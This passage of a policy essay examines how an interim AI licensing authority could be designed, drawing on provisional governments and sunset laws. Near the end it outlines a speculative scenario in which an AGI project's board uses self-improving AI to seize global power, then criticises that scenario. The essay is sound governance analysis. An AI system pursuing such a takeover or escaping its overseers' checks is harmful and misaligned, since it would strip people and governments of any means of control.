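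Drafters sometimes need more time, and a charter that allows no extension may force them to submit a bad text or miss the deadline. But Nepal's assembly extended its own term repeatedly until judges stopped it. The charter should therefore allow only one extension, approved by a two-thirds vote of the body that will ratify the text. That body should be able to grant any period up to six months, unlike Iraq's assembly, which could take only six months or nothing.

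### Ratification, and the rules left behind

A national legislature would normally pass the permanent law itself. If its own committee wrote the draft, the court's certificate would be the main outside check. A referendum would give the law more authority, but given Bangladesh's experience, voters should be able to vote on each disputed point separately.

A treaty could require ratification by every important state before it takes effect, as the test ban treaty does, or by a smaller number, as Intelsat did. Requiring every important state gives the United States and China a veto each, while accepting a smaller number may leave them both out. A compromise would let the treaty take effect among the states that had ratified it and oblige them to hold a conference after three years to reconsider the terms for those outside.

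Once the permanent law takes effect, somebody has to decide whether each interim rule continues until repealed, as in Iraq, or lapses unless the legislature passes it, as in Bangladesh. Alexander Hamilton made an early case for forcing a vote when, as Gersen recounts, he defended the two-year limit on army funding in the US Constitution. He argued that the limit would oblige legislators to reconsider whether the country needed an army, and to vote on it in front of their constituents.

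Later experience is less encouraging. Many American states passed laws in the 1970s that would close agencies unless legislators renewed them. These laws soon lost favour because the reviews took a lot of work and seemed to achieve little. Kysar (2011) also doubts that sunset clauses tend to give lawmakers better information or more flexibility. Jones and Quandt, in *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws*, are more positive and associate the most consistent gains with sunsets for agencies. They conclude that sunsets work best when expiry is a credible threat and renewal is an active choice.

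Bangladesh's parliament had to choose actively, but it did so in a rush. An AI charter could stagger the deadlines. If the authority left behind 30 rules, ten could expire six months after the permanent law took effect, ten more after nine months and the last ten after a year, unless the legislature re-enacted them.

The permanent law could also keep a few urgent rules for a fixed time through transitional provisions. *Playing for constitutional time* (Ginsburg and Alston, 2017) discusses such provisions, alongside interim constitutions, as a way to manage a change of regime. Either way, acts the authority has completed should stay valid, so that if a company trained a model under a proper licence, that licence is not invalidated retroactively.

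### The day after the deadline: an invented example

The remaining clause, the default rule, is the hardest to write. Suppose a legislature creates an AI authority on 1 January 2028 with a 24-month mandate. Its seven commissioners license every training run above a set amount of computing power. To get a licence, a company must protect the model's weights from theft, let outside testers examine the model before release, and report serious incidents. The authority has also made rules on fees and how companies may advertise their models. A legislative committee is writing the permanent law, but no law is in place when the mandate runs out on 31 December 2029.

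Suppose first that all the rules lapse. On 1 January 2030 nobody needs a licence, and a company that finished training a model in December can release it without outside tests. Another company, which could have started a large training run in November, has probably waited until January to avoid applying for a licence. The commissioners' posts have ended, and nobody can demand a report if a model they licensed a week earlier breaks into a bank's computers.

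The article *After the sunset* argues that temporary laws can keep affecting people's behaviour after they expire. Companies that have hired testers and made promises to customers may well keep testing, but the least careful ones will probably stop. People who want no rules therefore gain from stalling, and need only keep the permanent law from winning a majority.

If all the rules continue instead, nothing changes on 1 January. The commissioners keep their jobs and powers, so they gain from delay. Companies that already hold licences may gain too, if new competitors find the conditions harder to meet. Campaigners also gain if they prefer the interim rules to any law the legislature is likely to pass. A small company that thinks the licensing limit is far too low has to wait until a majority agrees on something better.

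The legislature could also have kept the safety rules in force while replacing the commissioners. Companies would still need licences and outside tests on 1 January, but the rules on fees and advertising would end. Seven reserve commissioners, named by the legislature at the start, would take over. They could grant or refuse licences under the existing rules but could not write new rules. A new committee would take over the drafting. If the old commissioners and drafters stalled, they would lose their places, and companies would still have to undergo the tests.

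Companies might still gain later, because a fixed limit on computing power restricts less as methods improve. Suppose developers learn each year to get the same abilities from half as much computing power. By 2032, a training run just below the licensing limit would produce a model that would have taken about four times the limit in 2030. Companies could then build very capable models without a licence and would have little reason to want a new law soon. The reserve commissioners should therefore be able to adjust the limit within a range set by the charter.

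### Who gains from delay

A default rule affects the law that legislators eventually pass, as well as what happens if they pass none. In a simple example, strictness runs from 0 (no rules) to 10 (all the interim rules), and two groups of legislators must agree before a law can pass. One group wants a law at 2 and the other wants one at 8, and each prefers whatever is closer to its own position.

| What happens without a law | Strictness without a law | Laws the two groups could agree on |
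|---|---|---|
| All rules lapse | 0 | Between 2 and 4 |
| All rules continue | 10 | Between 6 and 8 |
| Only the safety rules continue | 5 | None |

If all the rules lapse when legislators fail to pass a law, the group that wants a light law will refuse anything stricter than 4, because having no rules is closer to what it wants. The group that wants a strict law will accept a law at 3, since the alternative is no rules. If all the rules continue instead, the positions reverse. The same legislators would pass a light law in the first case and a strict one in the second, purely because the default is different.

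The charter's central trade-off is between automatic expiry and automatic continuation. Automatic expiry disciplines the authority, because its commissioners lose their powers unless a law passes, but it rewards people who want no rules. Automatic continuation puts the pressure on opponents of the rules and rewards the authority. The default matters so much because, as Gersen points out, blocking a repeal is almost certainly easier than passing a new law. The CPA's orders lasted in Iraq for the same reason. When Congress debated its first import duties in 1789, Elbridge Gerry warned that without an end date the president or a single house could block a repeal.

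A temporary exemption from part of the EU's privacy law expired on 3 April 2026. It had allowed messaging services to voluntarily scan for child sexual abuse material while legislators negotiated a permanent law. National governments wanted to extend the exemption unchanged until 2028, but members of the European Parliament insisted on changing its scope, according to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on extending ePrivacy Directive derogation fail* (2026). The European Parliament's *Child sexual abuse online* (2026) reports that Parliament rejected the extension by 311 votes to 228.

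In July the governments reinstated the exemption until April 2028 and accepted one of Parliament's amendments, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU fills legal gap on child-abuse material* (2026). Expiry seems to have strengthened the side that wanted a narrower rule, as the example predicts. The temporary rule had given the companies a permission, so narrowing it meant restricting them more. A licensing rule for AI would restrict companies, so they would gain if it expired.

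The example has two limits. First, both sides let the exemption lapse for more than three months even though they both wanted some version of it. Parliament had been willing to extend a narrower one until August 2027. Second, the lapse did not produce a permanent law. Legislators were still negotiating one when they revived the temporary law, and Euronews' *EU countries consider risky move to revive message-scanning regime* (2026) had reported in June that reviving it could derail those talks.

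Keeping only the safety rules avoids a dangerous gap, but the interim arrangement could last for years. As the table shows, at 5 one group prefers the existing rules to anything stricter, and the other prefers them to anything lighter. New commissioners and drafters would not change that.

South Africa's rule, which lowered the majority needed in the second round, offers a way out. If the new committee's text could pass with fewer votes, one group might be able to win without the other, but neither would know before the deadline which group that would be. Legislators who dislike risk should then prefer a guaranteed compromise near 5 to an even chance of 2 or 8. But a group that was confident of winning the second round would have a strong reason to wait for it.

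Even so, this combination seems the best default for an AI authority. Gersen favours temporary laws for newly recognised risks because first attempts at policy are likely to contain mistakes. That is a good reason to let the commissioners' mandate and the less important rules end on time, but a weaker one for ending model testing on a fixed date, because in a few months without tests a company could release something that nobody can take back.

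The charter would have to name the safety rules that continue, such as those on licences, outside tests, incident reports and the protection of model weights. If it left the choice to the authority's commissioners, they could keep almost any rule in force by calling it a safety rule.

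## Where the comparison with a state fails

A provisional government takes over when the old constitution has lost its force. In the countries where companies build frontier AI, the constitutions are still in force, and the legislatures, courts and agencies still work. Citizens there would live under the same constitutions whatever an interim AI authority did.

### Legislatures and courts are still sitting

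De Gaulle and Bremer claimed the power to legislate, but an AI authority would normally receive its power from a legislature. Legislatures routinely delegate such powers. US federal agencies publish more than 2,000 final regulations a year on average, according to *Federal Rulemaking* (2026), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO. An agency usually publishes a proposal, invites comments and then issues the rule.

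An agency that can't wait may issue an interim final rule, which binds people at once and invites comments afterwards. The agency needs either permission from Congress or "good cause", meaning the usual procedure would be impracticable, unnecessary or against the public interest. GAO examined 116 major rules of this kind from January 2013 to January 2025. Agencies cited good cause for 82 of them and asked for comments on nearly all.

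Federal courts review such claims (Congressional Research Service, 2025). In December 2020 a judge rejected two rules that tightened visas for skilled workers, because the government had not shown a close enough connection between them and the pandemic. Congress can also reject a rule by passing a resolution, though the president may veto it.

The United States has tried an interim final rule on AI. Faegre Drinker's *U.S. Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025) describes export controls that took effect on 13 January 2025 and gave companies until 15 May to comply and to comment. A new president had taken office by then, and his administration announced in May that it would rescind the rule. Iraq's parliament, by contrast, took years to end the contractor immunity it had inherited.

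The EU puts tighter limits on its executive. Under the EU AI Act's *Delegation of Power and Committee Procedure*, the European Commission has the power, for five years at a time, to change certain parts of the Act, including the thresholds that decide which models face the strictest duties. The European Parliament or the Council can block a change within three months or revoke the power at any time. But the power renews automatically for another five years unless one of them objects, and revoking it leaves earlier changes in force.

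Delegated power therefore removes most of the doubt about an authority's mandate, but temporary rules still tend to last. *Interim Final Rules*, from the think tank American Action Forum, traced 1,392 significant temporary rules that American agencies had issued since late 1993 and found that the agencies had never replaced 852 of them, or 61 per cent. An earlier study by Michael Asimow put the share at between 42 and 53 per cent in three sample periods. The Forum takes this as a sign of abuse, which may be too harsh, because some of the rules probably dealt with a single emergency or drew no serious objections.

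Other signs suggest that starting with an interim rule affects the final one. Stanley, in *Skipping Notice and Comment Over Time*, cites scholars who argue that an agency becomes reluctant to change a rule it already administers. Seidenfeld (2023) warns that the final version might be worse than a rule written after ordinary consultation. The agency also writes both versions, so the risk of self-dealing remains. The Forum suggests that interim rules should expire after a fixed period, such as three years, unless the agency finalises them.

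For any country with a working legislature, delegated rule-making with such an expiry date is a better model than a provisional government, because it has established procedures for comment and appeal. A separate interim authority makes sense mainly where no agency has the staff or legal power to make the rules, and even then it could use the same procedures. The constitutional cases remain useful for the permanent law, because a legislature still has to decide who drafts it and what happens if the deadline passes.

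Governments can also avoid these procedures by keeping an arrangement voluntary. Stanger describes a June 2026 American order under which companies may give the government up to 30 days' early access to certain frontier models. Officials showed the detailed framework privately to a handful of companies in August and do not plan to publish it, whereas a binding rule would normally have to be published.

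### Many governments and no single electorate

French voters could reject the draft constitution of May 1946 because they were the people who would live under it. A model trained in California can affect people in almost every country, and no electorate includes all of them.

Under a treaty, states take the place of voters, and each ratifies by its own procedure. A parliament can refuse in some states, while in others unelected rulers consent on behalf of everyone else. Forethought points out that if each country had one vote, about 100 smaller countries would each have at least 100 times as much voting power per person as the United States. If votes were allocated by population, China and India would together have about a third, which the United States would be unlikely to accept.

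The political theorist Hélène Landemore, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, proposes asking the world's people directly, in three stages:

1. AI models question hundreds of millions of users about what the technology should and should not do, and produce an interim draft within months. The results show where regions disagree.
2. Participants discuss the draft with each other online, with AI systems as facilitators.
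3. Local and national citizens' assemblies, with referendums where possible, feed into a global assembly that can ratify, amend or replace the earlier text.

The early stages have precedents. In 2025 Anthropic used an AI interviewer to question nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries within a week. In 2022 Meta brought together almost 6,500 people from 32 countries to discuss harassment in virtual reality. But a product's users are not a representative sample of humanity, and the companies would control the models that summarise what people said. Landemore cites a comparison in *The Economist* between 25 models and surveys from 88 countries, which found that the models' values were often more extreme than the average respondent's.

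Discussion can also change what people want. Stanger reports that in Taiwan's consultation on fraudulent advertisements, support for forcing platforms to disclose how their algorithms work fell by 27.5 points after citizens weighed the drawbacks. A quick survey would have recorded only their earlier opinion. Even an online project in Warren County, Kentucky, which drew nearly 8,000 participants, a large number for a local consultation, reached only about 5 per cent of residents.

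Landemore replies that early democratic constitutions excluded women, and later generations corrected them rather than voiding them. That is true, but those constitutions had electorates that could grow. In her plan, the correction would have to come from the third stage, which needs public money and the cooperation of governments. She also accepts that the final text would not be legally binding, and compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce but which governments and campaigners invoke.

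Drafters could learn a good deal from public consultation on this scale, and a treaty could require them to publish their responses, but consultation can't replace ratification. The French lesson is that outsiders should be able to refuse a text and know what follows if they do. Here they could refuse only through their national parliaments, which leaves out people whose parliaments have no real power.

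### Companies that know more than the drafters

Drafters of an AI law need facts that only the companies have, whereas people who write a constitution know roughly as much about parliaments and courts as those who will run them.

In 2026, Anthropic gave unusually wide access to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR's researchers examined internal data for about 11 weeks and interviewed staff. Their *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the information could help other developers move faster.

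The redactions limited what the public could learn more than what METR could. According to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026), METR judged that Anthropic's own August risk report understated how much the company's progress was speeding up. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed a threshold that Anthropic had set as an early warning. A legislator who had only the company's report would have seen less reason for concern.

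This weakens the advice to use independent drafters, who can't write good rules about things they aren't allowed to see. The charter's rule that companies give evidence but have no vote is still sound, but it needs to be backed by a power to demand the evidence, a power the EU's AI Office has had since August 2026. Anthropic's worry about rivals is reasonable, and confidentiality can deal with it. METR kept the right to disclose that redactions had affected its findings, and an authority's own testers should have the same right. But METR had access by invitation, and another company could decline to offer it.

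A developer can also train its next model in another country if it dislikes the rules, whereas no French party could take its voters abroad if it disliked the constitution. A country's rules on sales still apply to a developer that wants customers there, but they don't cover a model used only inside the company's own laboratories, and the country's rules on training don't apply abroad. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Anthropic itself has called for a verifiable global mechanism to slow or pause frontier development.

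Moving to another country is expensive for a developer, which needs chips, electricity and staff there, and governments can restrict exports. For an authority in a country that already hosts frontier companies, their control of information is probably a greater obstacle than their ability to leave. A country without them has less to offer these companies and less to threaten them with.

### A subject that changes during the drafting

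Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that the company's model Claude led under 1 per cent of its AI research and development in February 2026 and 26 per cent in August. A committee that began drafting an AI law that February and took 16 months, the average for a constitution, would have finished in June 2027, ten months after the August estimate.

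The figure covers only one company, which used its own models to rate the work. Soni (2026) adds in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* that no part of the work ran fully autonomously, although Claude collaborated with people on more than 90 per cent of it. The figure is also a share, so it can't keep multiplying at that rate without passing 100 per cent, and it doesn't measure how capable the models are.

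Other evidence points the same way. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on benchmarks of well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, but warned that the speed-up might not extend to messier work, which is harder to grade. Tests also stop measuring progress once AI systems reach the top score. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a benchmark on reproducing research results where AI systems succeeded about 20 per cent of the time in 2024 and reached the top fifteen months later.

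The European Commission published its draft AI Act in April 2021, a year and a half before ChatGPT came out. Legislators then had to add rules for general-purpose models during the negotiations, and the Act wasn't signed until June 2024. They amended it two years later.

A two-year limit on drafting therefore seems less suitable for AI than it was for South Africa. Shortening it to six months would not solve the problem, because the law would start to go out of date as soon as it passed. A constitution deals with change by fixing who decides and leaving most of the details to later laws. An AI law can do the same, which is another reason to let a regulator change the licensing limit within a set range.

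Even choosing what to measure is difficult. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November that companies adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before its later training. A company would not cross a limit until it had reached a set milestone in understanding and monitoring its models. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the idea in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and published his company's figures, but pointed out drawbacks. Loss does not reflect later training, when models learn to write code and solve scientific problems, so two models with the same loss could differ greatly in what they can do. A law that set a loss limit in 2026 might miss the improvements that mattered most by 2028.

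### Decisions that nobody can reverse

A later regulator can cancel a licence, just as Bangladesh's parliament could drop an ordinance it disliked. But once a company publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy them, and the copies remain even if the permission to publish later lapses.

Suppose an authority must decide whether a company may publish the weights of a new model. Waiting a year for more tests would deprive the public of 10 units of benefit. The model has a 5 per cent chance of enabling 500 units of harm, which the tests would reveal in time. Publishing now has an expected harm of 25 units, so waiting is better even though the model is probably safe.

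Companies may object that somebody else will publish a similar model anyway. If there is a 70 per cent chance of this, and the rival model has the same benefits and dangers, waiting would prevent only 7.5 units of expected harm. But the public would also lose only 3 units of expected benefit, because people could use the rival model instead. Waiting is still the better choice, though by a smaller margin. The company's own loss of business might not shrink as much, which gives it a reason to stress this argument.

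The objection is stronger for models behind the frontier. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* reports that by March 2026 the best model with secret weights led the best one with published weights by only 3.3 per cent on a widely used ranking. Banning the release of a model that is no better than those already published would achieve little.

These decisions undermine the idea that temporary rules are safe because someone can correct them later. The charter should therefore keep its stricter rule for publishing weights, even if most other interim rules are easy to change.

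Companies already make some of these choices without any authority. Stanger notes that in April 2026 Anthropic offered its most capable model to about 50 vetted partners instead of releasing it to the public. She thinks this decision may well have been responsible, but objects that one private firm made it alone. Delaying an interim authority until its charter is perfect would leave such decisions with companies.

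### An authority that gains power from AI

An authority that builds or controls advanced AI might become more powerful as the AI improves, whereas a commission that licenses restaurants doesn't gain power when the food gets better. Forethought makes a version of this argument in which the first project to develop AGI becomes a world government without anyone having planned it.

The argument assumes that developers can make an AGI follow the aims they choose. The project must decide whose instructions the AGI follows. The obvious choice is the project's governing board, which would also make the final decision on any changes to those instructions. If AI then improves itself quickly enough, the board would soon control systems far more capable than people. It might use them to automate almost the whole economy, build an army, disarm other countries and stop anyone else from developing similar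 systems. Nobody could force the board to share its power, though it could still choose to.

The likelihood of this depends on how fast the improvement comes, how long it continues and how little the project needs from outsiders. Forethought considers a private company the least likely to reach this position, because its own government can watch it and take it over by force. A national project faces other countries, which could threaten war or cut off the machines and materials for making chips. An alliance would be harder to stop, since it could include the whole chip supply chain and more of the world's armed forces.

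Sharing a project among several governments reduces the danger that one of them becomes a dictatorship, which is why Forethought prefers it, but it also removes some of the outside powers that could have checked the project. Countries left out might steal the model weights, cut corners on safety to catch up, or attack. Forethought's draft treaty promises to respect outsiders' sovereignty, but that promise would give them little protection because nobody could resist the body making it.

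The scenario has several weak points. Automating an economy or building an army takes factories, energy and raw materials, and other governments would have time to react while the project obtained them. Disarming every nuclear power without a war is the least supported step. The board might also have control only on paper if the host government seized the data centres or the staff refused orders. Forethought itself calls the scenario speculative and says it holds its conclusions weakly.

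The first project might also have only a small lead. The AI Index reports that in March 2026 four companies were within 25 points of each other in a ranking based on human votes. On that scale, a 25-point lead means winning about 54 votes in 100. But public rankings leave out unreleased models, and a small lead could grow if each generation of AI sped up the next. METR found no shortage of computing power or data holding back Anthropic's progress, but it reported that AI could not yet make major contributions on its own to the most important parts of training.

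The argument is too uncertain to justify treating every AI regulator as a future world government. A body that licenses other people's models and owns none gains much less from AI progress than one that builds AGI, so separate bodies should do the two jobs. If a body does build AGI, a sunset clause will constrain it only as far as governments can enforce the clause. Member governments would need physical safeguards in place before the project succeeds, while they can still refuse to take part.

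### Armed rivals in ordinary transitions

Someone could object that provisional governments faced all of this too. De Gaulle's took power during a world war. South Africa's negotiators dealt with a government that still controlled the army, and Nepal's dealt with rebels who had recently been fighting. People died in all these conflicts, and no later constitution could undo those deaths.

Written limits on power have always needed someone to enforce them. Pétain ignored his, and his rule ended because the Allies defeated Germany, which he depended on. In South Africa the limits held partly because each side could still do the other serious damage. An AI authority also needs outsiders strong enough to hold it to its rules.

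The comparison holds less well for the scale of a mistake. Pétain's regime did terrible harm, but governments and armies outside France could help to end it. An AI model's published weights can spread to every country at once, and no foreign army can recover all the copies.

The comparison is weakest for an authority that builds AGI. Every ruler so far has needed soldiers, officials and judges, and many transitions began when enough of them stopped obeying. Bangladesh's students succeeded in 2024 partly because the military joined the talks on a new government instead of keeping Hasina in power. If AI systems could do the work of an army and a civil service, a ruler would no longer depend on people's obedience. No provisional government has had such systems, so past transitions offer little guidance on how to remove one that does.
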